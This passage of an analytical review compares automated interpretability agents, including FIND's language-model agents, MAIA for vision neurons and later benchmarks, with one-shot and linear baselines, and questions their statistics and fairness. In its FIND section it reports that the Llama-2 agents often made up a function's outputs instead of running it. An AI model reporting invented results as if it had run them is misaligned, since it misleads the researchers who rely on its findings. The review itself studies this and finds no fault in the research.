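| Llama-2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

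Schwettmann and colleagues write that agents outperform non-interactive methods, and MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an article from their own laboratory, repeats the claim. The table mostly contradicts this claim for agents working alone. On entities, using exemplars alone scored higher than the agent with every backbone model, by 0.33 with GPT-4. On relations, the GPT-4 agent working alone led by 0.04. With 75 functions and ten tests each, that is 30 answers out of 750, or less than two standard errors even if all the answers were independent. The two Llama-2 agents had smaller leads and interacted little with the functions. They often made up a function's outputs instead of running it, and averaged 1.4 rounds of interaction, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.

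The claim is better supported for agents that started from exemplars. They beat exemplars alone in six of the eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Most of the differences are small, but GPT-4's gain on relations, from 0.74 to 0.92, is too large to be noise. On entities, GPT-4's experiments added nothing to its score, possibly because two good words identify a concept well enough for such a lenient test.

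All three methods used the same backbone, so a stronger language model can't explain GPT-4's gain on relations, but seeing more inputs could. The agent saw the ten exemplars plus everything it chose to test, while the one-shot method saw only the ten. Schwettmann and colleagues did not give the one-shot method a longer fixed list, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the inputs and how much from having more of them.

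The paper's other main result is that the best method fails to describe 48% of the functions adequately. This figure doesn't follow directly from the published scores. Weighting the GPT-4 agent's scores by the number of functions gives a failure rate of 42% if success on the text-editing functions is judged by the unit test, and 68% if it is judged by the code. GPT-4's code was right for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the text-editing ones, although its verbal descriptions of the text-editing functions scored 0.82. Numeric and text-editing functions account for most of the failures in both calculations. Schwettmann and colleagues published no scores for exemplars alone on these two types, so the comparison between methods covers only 275 of the 2,275 functions.

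### Where the agents looked

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the agents' searches were too narrow. Language models tend to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which often have nothing to do with the hidden concept. GPT-4 did this even though it was instructed to choose varied words, including obscure and abstract ones.

A bad start is hard to recover from, because a wrong guess usually gives no hint about where to look next. The functions for sailing and cryptocurrencies, for example, returned an average of 0.001 for unrelated words. GPT-4 tested 25 words in the road transport dialogue. If one word in a hundred activates a function, 25 random words have a 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, chance of including at least one that does. Deliberately ordinary words would do worse than random ones on an unusual concept.

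This may also explain why GPT-4 on its own did so much better on relations than on entities. The instructions for relation functions narrowed the search by suggesting places, events and people as inputs, and 19 of the 25 basic relations take a place or a person.

Agents that sample too little can also easily miss corrupted intervals. The finite ones are 5 to 20 units long, while ten evenly spaced tests between −128 and 128 are more than 25 units apart. Tamar Rott Shaham, one of the lead researchers, told MIT CSAIL that agents probably overlooked irregular behaviour because they sampled too little.

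The obvious objection to the comparison is that the one-shot method's exemplars came from people who knew the answer. For each function, two of the ten words came from a list people had written for that concept, and the other eight were distractors from lists for other concepts. The agent had to find such words itself, which is the hardest part of the task.

The result still has some value, because real one-shot methods also receive relevant inputs, and they can find exemplars in a large dataset without knowing the answer. But the dataset has to contain the concept, the search takes compute, and the results are messier than two words picked by hand. FIND's agents had no dataset to search. A fairer test would run every function on the same few thousand words and give both methods the results. The current comparison is good evidence that agents benefit from relevant starting inputs, but it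 only weakly supports the claim that one-shot methods describe units better.

### Newer models on similar tasks

No one appears to have published a rerun of FIND with models from 2025 or 2026, but several later studies used similar problems. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to work out hidden programs, artificial languages and equations. They gave it random examples rather than hand-picked ones, and its answers stopped improving after about ten. When it could follow those ten with its own queries, its answers kept improving on all three types of problem.

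Geng and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same queries and results as a fixed list, and it did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself. This is close to the comparison missing from FIND, since both versions had the same data. However, the fixed list also left out the written analysis that had accompanied the queries. The score for programs was 50.8 when queries came with analysis and 43.4 when they didn't, so some of the benefit of running experiments may come from writing analysis between them.

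*ExplorationBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison with ten recent systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of its two tests, a system gets a small programming language with a misleading manual. For example, the language silently changes every whole number, so a command to print 100 prints 127. The system runs its own programs for four rounds and then tries to solve 70 new problems without tools. The best run solved 89.0% of them. Nine of the ten systems were less accurate when they were shown a replay of their own best experiments instead of choosing which experiments to run.

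That comparison favours free choice, because it sets the best of three free runs against a single replay. The three runs of one system, Kimi K3, ranged from 5.7% to 79.0%, so part of the drop may be because the best run was lucky. Variation this large is also a reason to be cautious about results from any agent that researchers have run only once.

Newer models still search too narrowly, but now they do so after finding a relevant input. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave 12 models three examples of a hidden category and up to 20 turns to identify it. The examples came from a narrower category, such as three vertebrates when the answer was "animal". A model that guesses "vertebrate" and tests only more vertebrates will get a yes every time. Only a test outside its guess, such as an insect, can reveal that the guess is too narrow.

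The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of games. Models that expected a larger share of their tests to confirm their guess tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78). Almost all the models had too narrow a guess in more than half of the turns. The design encourages this by starting from narrow examples, but real exemplars are often narrow too, and an agent that tests only similar inputs will repeat their bias.

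Better instructions can help. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested two prompts that psychologists had developed for people, on a version of the task with hidden rules about three numbers. The first is an instruction to try a test that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. The second is to give two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. The average success rate rose from 42% to 56% among the six models that reason before answering. Among the five that answer directly, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

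## Neurons in vision models: the MAIA agent

The agents in FIND could test only words and numbers, and they had no dataset to search for relevant ones. Much of the same MIT group removed both limits in MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which studies image networks and can look up a neuron's exemplars before it tests anything. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) found in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* that MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than those of MILAN, the captioner from 2022, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts. But MAIA also uses a far stronger model than MILAN does, so this result alone can't show that experiments help. The paper's smaller comparisons are better evidence on that question, and they favour the experimental loop, although by very different amounts.

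### How MAIA works

MAIA is built on GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The prompt documents a small Python library and gives a task, such as describing unit 122 in layer 4 of the image classifier ResNet-152. GPT-4V replies with a hypothesis and a program to test it. Ordinary software runs the program and sends back the results, and GPT-4V revises the hypothesis and writes the next program. When it is ready to answer, it writes a short label and a longer description.

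One function in the library runs the neuron on a list of images. It returns the activation for each image, with a copy that highlights the most active region. The other main functions are MAIA's tools:

- The exemplar tool returns the 15 images that activate the neuron most among the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- The generation tool draws new images with Stable Diffusion v1.5, from prompts that MAIA writes.
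- The editing tool changes part of an image with another model, InstructPix2Pix, for example by putting antelope horns on a horse.
- The description tools pass images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments and reports what the highlighted regions show or have in common.

The fresh copy is meant to limit confirmation bias, since a model whose context already mentions neckties may report them in an ambiguous picture. MAIA chooses the order of its experiments, but it often starts with exemplars.

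MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes this process for one neuron. The neuron's exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA hypothesized that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. It could not tell which from the photographs, because chins and neckties appear together in pictures of people wearing ties. MAIA therefore generated and edited images to test each hypothesis separately. In one experiment, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the neuron's activation.

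A one-shot method could have guessed "neckties" from the same exemplars, but it could not have tested that guess. The experiment doesn't show what else activates the neuron. A scarf or a necklace might, and MAIA would have to test them to find out.

### Predicting activations on new images

For the main test, Rott Shaham and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from a range of layers in each of three networks: ResNet-152, DINO (a vision transformer trained without labels) and CLIP's image encoder. MAIA and MILAN described all 300 neurons. Human experts described a quarter of them, writing programs and running experiments with the same library and instructions as MAIA.

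The test then turns each description into images:

1. GPT-4 reads the description and writes seven prompts for images that should strongly activate the neuron, and seven for unrelated images. For "intricate masks", a Venetian mask would be in the first group and a red bus in the second.
2. The prompts from all the descriptions of that neuron go into one pool. With three descriptions, the pool has 42 prompts.
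3. For each description, a second copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, draws the images, and the researchers average the neuron's activations on each group of seven.

A good description should yield a high average activation on the positive images and a low one on the neutral images. MAIA's average on positive images was higher than MILAN's in all three networks and often close to the experts'. Averages on neutral images were similar for MAIA, MILAN and the experts. The pattern remained when the researchers converted activations to percentiles, so a few neurons with very large activations do not explain it.

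The difference between the two averages is essentially MAD on generated images, which barely falls when a description is too narrow. Rott Shaham and colleagues argue that the shared pool helps with this problem. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, and one description mentions only trains. If another description mentions dogs, the pool will contain dog prompts, and GPT-4 may pick some of them as poor fits for "trains". The images generated from those prompts activate the neuron, which raises the average on neutral images and lowers the narrow description's score.

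A description that omits something the neuron responds to is penalized, but only modestly. Suppose a pool of 42 prompts has 18 that show trains, three that show dogs and 21 that show neither. The seven worst fits for "trains" come from the 24 prompts without trains. If GPT-4 picks among them at random, on average 7 × 3 ÷ 24, or about 0.9, of the seven will show a dog. If the neuron's activation is 1 on both trains and dogs, "trains" scores about 0.88 and "trains or dogs" scores 1. If its activation on dogs is only 0.6, the incomplete description can score higher. "Trains" then scores about 0.93, while "trains or dogs" scores 0.83 if its seven best fits are four trains and three dogs. If none of the descriptions mentions dogs, the pool probably contains no dogs, and omitting them doesn't lower the score.

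The test may also favor MAIA in two other ways. MAIA had already tested its hypotheses on generated images, whereas MILAN had worked only from exemplars. GPT-4 also writes and picks the prompts, and it may understand MAIA's labels better than MILAN's because the closely related GPT-4V wrote them. Neither seems likely to explain why MAIA leads in every network, but both make the size of its lead hard to interpret.

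### Keeping the backbone and removing the experiments

GPT-4V might have written better descriptions than MILAN without running any experiments. The paper's ablation study controls for this better because it removed some of MAIA's tools but kept GPT-4V. One version could look up exemplars but not generate images, which makes it close to a one-shot method that uses the same model as MAIA.

The researchers ran these versions on the neurons that experts had also described, about 25 per network, and scored them with the predictive test. The table shows the average activation on positive images minus the average on neutral ones.

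| Network | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 − 1.54 = 1.99 | 3.56 − 1.33 = 2.23 | 4.64 − 1.53 = 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.48 + 0.37 = 1.85 | 1.98 + 0.23 = 2.21 | 1.88 + 0.27 = 2.15 |
| CLIP | 2.34 − 1.90 = 0.44 | 3.62 − 1.75 = 1.87 | 4.34 − 1.90 = 2.44 |

The appendix labels these columns only by image source. The middle column is probably MAIA without exemplars, and the last is probably MAIA with all its tools, using DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion, judging by the order in which the paper describes the three versions.

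Generating images worked better than looking at exemplars in every network, but the gain varied a lot. On CLIP, the descriptions from exemplars alone hardly separated positive images from neutral ones, and generating images with Stable Diffusion raised the difference from 0.44 to 1.87. On ResNet-152 and DINO, it raised the difference by only 0.24 and 0.36. The appendix gives no standard errors for these averages, and with about 25 neurons per network, the two smaller gains could be due to chance.

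MAIA did better still with DALL-E 3 on ResNet-152 and CLIP, though not on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. That may be right, but the published protocol also used DALL-E 3 to generate the test images, so MAIA may have done better partly because its experiments used images from the same generator.

If the middle column does show MAIA without exemplars, the result is surprising, because on FIND's entity functions GPT-4 did much worse when it had to find relevant words itself than when it received two good ones. Neurons in image networks may be easier to investigate without good starting inputs. They often activate somewhat even on a poorly chosen image, and the highlighted region gives a hint about what to try next. The scoring on generated images could also partly explain the result.

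So the loop probably improves MAIA's descriptions, at least of CLIP neurons. But the ablation doesn't control for computation, because a run that uses only exemplars requires less of it than one that also generates and tests images.

MAIA's performance also depends on its backbone model. When Rott Shaham and colleagues ran it on freely available vision-language models, it did far worse than with GPT-4V, although first experiments suggested that fine-tuning could help.

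### Synthetic neurons

Real neurons have no known correct descriptions to check answers against, so the researchers also built 85 synthetic neurons, much as they had written functions for FIND. Each synthetic neuron combines two existing models. Grounding DINO (a different model from the DINO network above) finds whatever a text prompt names in an image, and SAM outlines it. If the prompt is "stripes", the neuron highlights the stripes, and its activation is Grounding DINO's confidence that the image contains them.

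About half of the neurons respond to one concept. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as shoes or boats, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The researchers took the concepts from the human descriptions used to train MILAN, so unfamiliar vocabulary probably did not put MILAN at a disadvantage.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the true concept and two descriptions and chose the description that matched it better. Ten workers judged each pair.

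| Comparison | Share of trials won by the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA against experts | 53% |
| Experts against MILAN | 83% |

The lead over MILAN is solid, since the margin of error with 850 judgements would be about three percentage points. The comparison with experts is much weaker because they described only a quarter of the neurons, which leaves about 210 judgements. The standard error is then √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 210), or 3.4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 60%. The paper gives 95% intervals of ±0.1 points or less for all three figures, which is far too narrow for this many judgements.

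The three percentages are also hard to reconcile. Experts beat MILAN with odds of 83 to 17, or 4.9, and MAIA beat MILAN with odds of 73 to 27, or 2.7. If the judges' preferences followed a single scale of quality, the experts' odds against MAIA would be 4.9 ÷ 2.7, or 1.8, and they would win 64% of direct comparisons, but they won only 47%. The quarter of the neurons that the experts described may have been unusual, or the judges may have used different criteria in different comparisons. Either way, the evidence that MAIA beats MILAN is much stronger than the evidence that it matches experts.

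In a forced choice, the judge also can't mark down the better description for being too narrow. In one example from the paper, the true concept is "tail" and the options are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is obviously better, but it leaves out smooth tails.

The synthetic neurons are also probably easier than many real ones, because they can only represent things that Grounding DINO can find from a text prompt. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that this excludes neurons that detect edges or the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle tyres.

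### Where MAIA goes wrong

One failure the researchers describe leads directly to narrow descriptions. MAIA sometimes generates an image that activates the neuron more than any of its exemplars, then bases its description on that image. In their example, a single underwater picture activated the neuron more than the exemplars did, and MAIA gave an over-specific description without further tests. The predictive test can easily miss this error, since more pictures of the same kind will also activate the neuron strongly.

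MAIA's instructions may encourage the habit. The published prompts for two related tasks instruct GPT-4V to update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in previous experiments. The experiment log can also include an instruction to continue when activations are below a threshold set by the exemplars. Both rules push the search towards the strongest activations. To find out where a description stops being true, MAIA would have to examine images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all just as closely.

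Other errors come from the image tools. InstructPix2Pix sometimes removes the wrong object or changes too much of the picture, and Stable Diffusion sometimes fails to follow negative instructions, such as a request for a flagpole without a flag. If the flag remains and the activation stays high, MAIA could wrongly conclude that the flag doesn't matter. The researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") instead of removals, but this did not prevent every failure.

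Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that MAIA still needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. They also warn that if MAIA finds no problem in a network, this is not evidence that there is none. MIT CSAIL also reports that MAIA tends to settle on an answer after very little evidence. The blind description tool was meant to reduce confirmation bias, but it can't help when MAIA fails to test a relevant image.

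### A dog classifier and a linear model

In another of the paper's tasks, descriptions matter only through their effect on accuracy, and a linear model is a natural baseline. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to tell four dog breeds apart. In the training images, each breed tends to appear against a particular background, such as snow or a beach. The test images pair breeds and backgrounds differently, so a unit that detects snow rather than a breed is useful in training but misleading in the test.

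The classifier's last layer has 512 units. The researchers first fitted a linear model that predicts the breed from these units' activations, which makes it a linear probe. Fitting it means minimising

prediction error + λ × Σ|wⱼ|

where the wⱼ are the model's weights. The second term is an L1 penalty, and a larger λ makes more of the weights exactly zero. The researchers set λ so that 50 units kept a weight. MAIA then experimented on each of the 50 and kept those that responded to one breed only, whatever the background. It kept 22, and the researchers fitted a new linear model to those without a penalty.

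*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* compares MAIA's selection of units with random selection, selection with a stronger L1 penalty, and selection by two versions of MILAN that relied on exemplars chosen in advance. One version used the original captioner and the other used GPT-4V. The paper also includes L1 models fitted to balanced data, in which breed and background are no longer linked.

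| How the units were chosen | Units | Data for the linear model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 512 | – | 73.1% |
| L1 penalty | 50 | unbalanced | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | unbalanced | 70.5% |
| L1 penalty | 22 | unbalanced | 75.7% |
| MILAN, original captioner | 23 | unbalanced | 78.6% |
| MILAN, GPT-4V | 23 | unbalanced | 69.0% |
| MAIA | 22 | unbalanced | 83.7% |
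| L1 penalty, tuned for accuracy | 147 | balanced | 83.0% |
| L1 penalty | 22 | balanced | 86.5% |

The two rows with GPT-4V as the backbone are the paper's clearest evidence that experiments help. GPT-4V chose units about as well as chance with exemplars alone, and gained almost 15 percentage points with MAIA's tools. This is because exemplars can be ambiguous. If they all show corgis on a beach, nobody can tell from them whether the unit detects the corgi or the beach, but MAIA can test this by generating a corgi in the snow and a dachshund on the beach. However, the task suits an agent unusually well, because breed and background are linked by design and an image generator can separate them.

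Whether MAIA beats the linear model depends on whether the data are balanced. On unbalanced data, MAIA's 22 units beat the L1 model's 22 by eight points. With only 320 balanced images, the L1 model beat MAIA by almost three points, while the other linear models had 2,534 unbalanced images available. Someone who can collect a few hundred balanced images would get a better classifier from the simple method.

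Even MAIA's eight-point lead doesn't come entirely from choosing better units. The researchers refitted MAIA's units without a penalty, but tested the 22-unit L1 model with its penalty still in place, which shrinks the weights as well as removing some. Refitting both models in the same way would have been fairer. MAIA's prompt also listed the backgrounds and defined a unit as spurious if it depended on anything other than the dog. This gave MAIA a hint that the L1 model didn't have about where to look for the problem, though not which background went with which breed.

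The table also omits one simple baseline. The dog pictures came from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and MAIA had v1.5 as a tool. The same generator could have produced a few dozen images of each breed on each background, and an L1 model could have used them as its balanced data. If those images had worked as well as real balanced data, this baseline would have beaten MAIA without an agent. The experiment shows that controlled images help a great deal, but not that a language model has to choose them one unit at a time.

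MAIA can also look for weaknesses in a whole classifier. The researchers asked it to find images that ResNet-152 was likely to misclassify, and it found that black labradors were more likely to be misclassified than yellow ones. They present this result as exploratory and do not compare MAIA with any other method. A simpler approach would be to sort labelled photographs of labradors by the classifier's confidence and look at the lowest ones. This would probably reveal the same bias if enough of the photographs showed black labradors.

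### Later versions

Several groups have since built on MAIA, but none has repeated its comparison with both a current backbone and a matched one-shot method. The closest successor is SAIA, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). SAIA looks for visual attributes that a network relies on. It keeps most of MAIA's tools but can write several blocks of code per experiment, reuse variables from earlier ones and display results in any format. It can also run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because both the interface and the backbone changed, an improvement over MAIA would not show which change was responsible.

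*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) cites OpenMAIA, a 2025 workshop version of MAIA that runs on open-source models. That would avoid the cost and rate limits of commercial models, which Rott Shaham and colleagues had complained about.

In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build image classifiers that rely on a few dozen SAE features instead of thousands. They recommend agents like MAIA for naming those few dozen, because experiments can find counterexamples that a single comparison with CLIP would miss, but consider them too expensive for a full set of SAE features. They also want a person to check the names, because someone who knows the subject may notice when the classifier uses a correctly named concept for a bad reason.

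MILAN is also no longer the only method that describes exemplars in free text. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) lists MAIA alongside Describe-and-Dissect. Describe-and-Dissect is a closer match for MAIA than the original MILAN because it uses pretrained language models instead of training its own captioner.

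## Human raters compare MAIA with older and cheaper methods

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng, UC San Diego, CVPR 2026) compared MAIA with Describe-and-Dissect and five methods that need less computing, all on the same two networks. Linear Explanations did best on both networks, even though the researchers allowed it only one concept per neuron. MAIA came last or close to last among the five methods that human raters scored. It had the strongest language model and took the most computing time, so a lack of either can't explain its poor result. It is less clear how much the comparison reveals about experiments in general, because Linear Explanations optimises almost the same quantity that the researchers used as the score.

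### What the raters did

Raters who see only a neuron's strongest exemplars can accept a description that is too narrow. One ResNet-50 neuron in the study is active on both trains and invertebrates. If its exemplars all showed trains, raters would accept "trains" as its description.

The San Diego researchers gave raters a simpler job. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a description, such as "ground beetle", and 15 images, and ticked the images that showed the thing described. They never saw the activations. The researchers then computed the correlation between the ticks and the activations. Correlation did best among the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested.

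The correlation is supposed to cover all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. One rating costs $0.004, so three ratings of every image would cost $600 for a single description, or $600,000 for the 1,000 descriptions in the study. The researchers spent only $2,160 by showing raters far fewer images and getting more information out of each rating.

### Choosing the images

Using fewer images is hard because most concepts are rare. The validation set has 50 images of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A random sample of 180 images has about a 16% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰) of including at least one image of a given class, and without one the correlation can't be computed.

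The researchers used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for this. Let ā be the neuron's activation on an image and c̄ the presence of the concept in it, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation is then the average of ā × c̄ over all images, and the estimate is least noisy if the chance of drawing an image is proportional to the size of ā × c̄. Nobody knows c̄ before the raters have answered, so the researchers estimated it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, as CLIP does. They drew each image x with probability

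q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

where q_SigLIP is proportional to the estimated size of ā × c̄, and p is 1/50,000 for every image. They then multiplied each image's contribution by p ÷ q, so an image with 40 times the usual chance of selection counts for a fortieth as much. The second term gives every image at least a fifth of its usual chance, which means that no image can count for more than five times its normal weight. SigLIP's mistakes therefore make the estimate noisier, but they don't push it in one direction.

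The benefit of guided sampling depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. In simulations with 180 images per neuron, guided sampling cut the average error from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detects almost perfectly. For concepts that it can hardly detect, the error was 27% with either kind of sampling. Overall, guided sampling needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

### Pooling raters who are often wrong

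The researchers also ran a trial on ten neurons with known ImageNet labels and estimated that a single rating was wrong about 23% of the time. If errors are independent, a majority vote among three raters is wrong with probability 3 × 0.23² × 0.77 + 0.23³, or about 13%. That is still far too high for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, majority votes on the whole set would produce about 6,700 false positives.

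Instead of a vote, the researchers used Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that the concept is present:

P(present | ratings) = P(ratings | present) × P(present) ÷ [P(ratings | present) × P(present) + P(ratings | absent) × P(absent)]

With a prior P(present) of 5% and an error rate of 23%, an image with two ticks out of three has a 15% probability of being an example, and an image with three out of three has a 66% probability. A majority vote would treat both images as certain examples. The researchers tried this calculation with the same 5% prior for every image, and with a separate prior for each image from SigLIP. If SigLIP's prior is 50%, two ticks out of three give 77%.

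Pooling ratings this way cut the number needed by a factor of about three, and the two techniques together cut costs by a factor of about 40. The main study used 180 images per description and three raters per image. With this many ratings, the researchers expected, based on the trial, a single description's score to have an error of 20% to 25%, so only averages over many neurons are very informative.

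### The scores

The neurons came from late layers of ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. Before hiring raters, the researchers ranked the methods automatically, using SigLIP to decide which images contained each concept. One of the methods was INVERT, a dissection method from 2023. It labels a neuron with the concept whose images the neuron's activations best separate from all other images, measured by AUC.

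| Method | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ViT-B-16 | Time for all 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | 1 hour |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | 1 hour |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 5 minutes |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 1 hour |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 55 hours |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 255 hours |
| Linear Explanations, from labels | 0.179 | 0.270 | 1 hour |
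| Linear Explanations, from SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.297 | 1 hour |

The times are approximate and assume a single graphics card. MAIA takes about seven and a half minutes per neuron. The researchers ran it on GPT-4o, which is newer and cheaper than the original GPT-4V, and on only 100 random neurons per network. That cost $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for ViT-B-16. They had also tried three open vision-language models, but these often failed to write code that ran.

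Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA mainly with MILAN, and MAIA beats MILAN by a wide margin here too. But MILAN is the weakest method in the table, so the original comparison was an easy test. MILAN's score on ViT-B-16 is partly an artefact, because MILAN and Network Dissection are designed to use a map of activations across the image, and these neurons have only one activation per image. Yet MILAN also came last on ResNet-50, where it had proper maps.

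Human raters then evaluated the five best methods, including the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations. All five described the same 100 neurons per network. The table shows average correlations with their standard errors, first with SigLIP's prior and then with an equal prior for every image.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, same prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, same prior |
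|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.245 ± 0.021 | 0.102 ± 0.012 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.157 ± 0.017 | 0.093 ± 0.014 |
| INVERT | 0.147 ± 0.005 | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.117 ± 0.020 | 0.064 ± 0.014 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.090 ± 0.015 | 0.069 ± 0.013 |
| MAIA | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.088 ± 0.010 | 0.126 ± 0.017 | 0.056 ± 0.012 |

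MAIA is last in three of the four columns and third in the other. In an earlier version of the study, with 90 images and two raters per image, Linear Explanations also came first on average and CLIP-Dissect second, with the other three methods almost tied.

All of these averages are low. A correlation of 0.245 means that the description accounts for about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation, although rater errors make the descriptions look worse than they are. A few neurons were much easier to describe. One in ViT-B-16 seems to activate only on alpine ibexes and mountain goats, and several neurons in that network had correlations above 0.5.

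### Was the winner fitted to the measure?

To a large extent, yes. Linear Explanations chooses concepts by how well they predict a neuron's activations. With a single concept, the mean squared error of the best linear fit is

σₐ² × (1 − ρ²)

where σₐ is the standard deviation of the activations and ρ is the correlation. The concept with the smallest error is therefore also the one with the strongest correlation. So the method searches its list for almost exactly what the study measures, while MAIA looks for whatever activates the neuron most.

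Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to estimate which concepts are present, and the researchers used SigLIP again for the automatic ranking, the choice of images and the preferred prior. When the method used dataset labels for that estimate instead, its automatic score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.241 to 0.179, below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT but still above MAIA.

The columns with the same prior for every image are fairer, because there SigLIP affects only which images the raters see. In these columns, Linear Explanations still clearly beats MAIA on both networks (p = 0.001 and 0.006), but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is no longer significant on either (p = 0.06 and 0.43). The researchers repeated the analysis with priors from the newer SigLIP 2, and the methods ranked in the same order on average, but the two SigLIP models probably make many of the same mistakes.

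The researchers also ran a test that did not use correlation or SigLIP's prior, but it did not include MAIA. For each class in three labelled image collections, they picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest to the class name and measured how well it detected the class. Linear Explanations did best on all three, though on one its AUC was 0.727 against CLIP-Dissect's 0.726.

Another reason for caution is that CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and Linear Explanations all come from the same laboratory as the study. But Describe-and-Dissect did about as badly as MAIA, so the results did not favor all of the laboratory's methods.

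CLIP-Dissect is probably the best baseline for judging MAIA here, because it doesn't optimise correlation and it also concentrates on the strongest images. With the same prior for every image, it leads MAIA by an average of 0.026 over the two networks, a little more than two standard errors. This is decent evidence that CLIP-Dissect, which takes five minutes per layer, beats MAIA with GPT-4o on these neurons.

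This comparison is much weaker evidence about the experimental loop, because the study didn't test MAIA without its experiments. The closest method is Describe-and-Dissect, which runs a fixed test on generated images. It used Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than GPT-4o, and took about a fifth of MAIA's time. MAIA's scores were still not clearly better, so choosing its own experiments brought no visible benefit on this measure.

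*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, has the same problem. It compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, none of them agents, on 50 neurons from each of six networks. A text-to-image model generated images from each description, and the benchmark compared the neuron's activations on those images with its activations on real ones. INVERT had the best AUC on four networks, tied on one and lost on one. CLIP-Dissect had the best mean activation difference on five of the six. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that AUC may be biased towards INVERT, because INVERT chooses its labels by AUC. Three of the six authors had also worked on INVERT.

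Oikarinen and colleagues later found that both measures fail basic tests, so CoSy can't show which of the two methods is better. It does support the low opinion of MILAN, which had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65, when guessing would give 0.5. An image generator can hardly draw some of MILAN's descriptions, such as "white areas" and "nothing", but MILAN also came last on ResNet-50 in the San Diego study, which used real images.

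### Too specific, or just uneven?

The San Diego researchers say MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did not beat simpler methods because both focus on the strongest activations, which leads to overly specific descriptions, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more.

The first reason is plausible, especially since MAIA's instructions push it towards ever higher activations. But the correlations can't confirm it, because they fall whether a description is too narrow, too broad or simply wrong. Measuring precision and recall separately would show which error is most common. Strong exemplars can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP-Dissect relies on them too and did better. Wording may explain the difference. CLIP-Dissect has to choose from a list of mostly common words, which are often fairly broad, while a language model can write a phrase that fits 15 images and little else.

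The evidence for the second reason is mixed. With 100 neurons, the standard deviation of a method's scores is ten times the standard error. With SigLIP's prior, MAIA's standard deviation is about 0.08 on ResNet-50 and 0.17 on ViT-B-16, the same as CLIP-Dissect's. Linear Explanations has 0.08 and 0.21. MAIA's scores therefore vary no more than those of the two best methods in absolute terms, but they vary more relative to its lower average. These figures also include rater errors and real differences between neurons, which could hide some of the variation in MAIA's writing.

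MAIA's outright failures are better evidence that it is unreliable. It returned no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and about 20 of the 100 ViT-B-16 neurons, so the researchers had to rerun it on those. Sometimes it answered "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't look for in a photograph. Such failures probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if a tenth of MAIA's final descriptions for ResNet-50 had scored zero, the rest would have averaged 0.110, still below CLIP-Dissect's 0.136.

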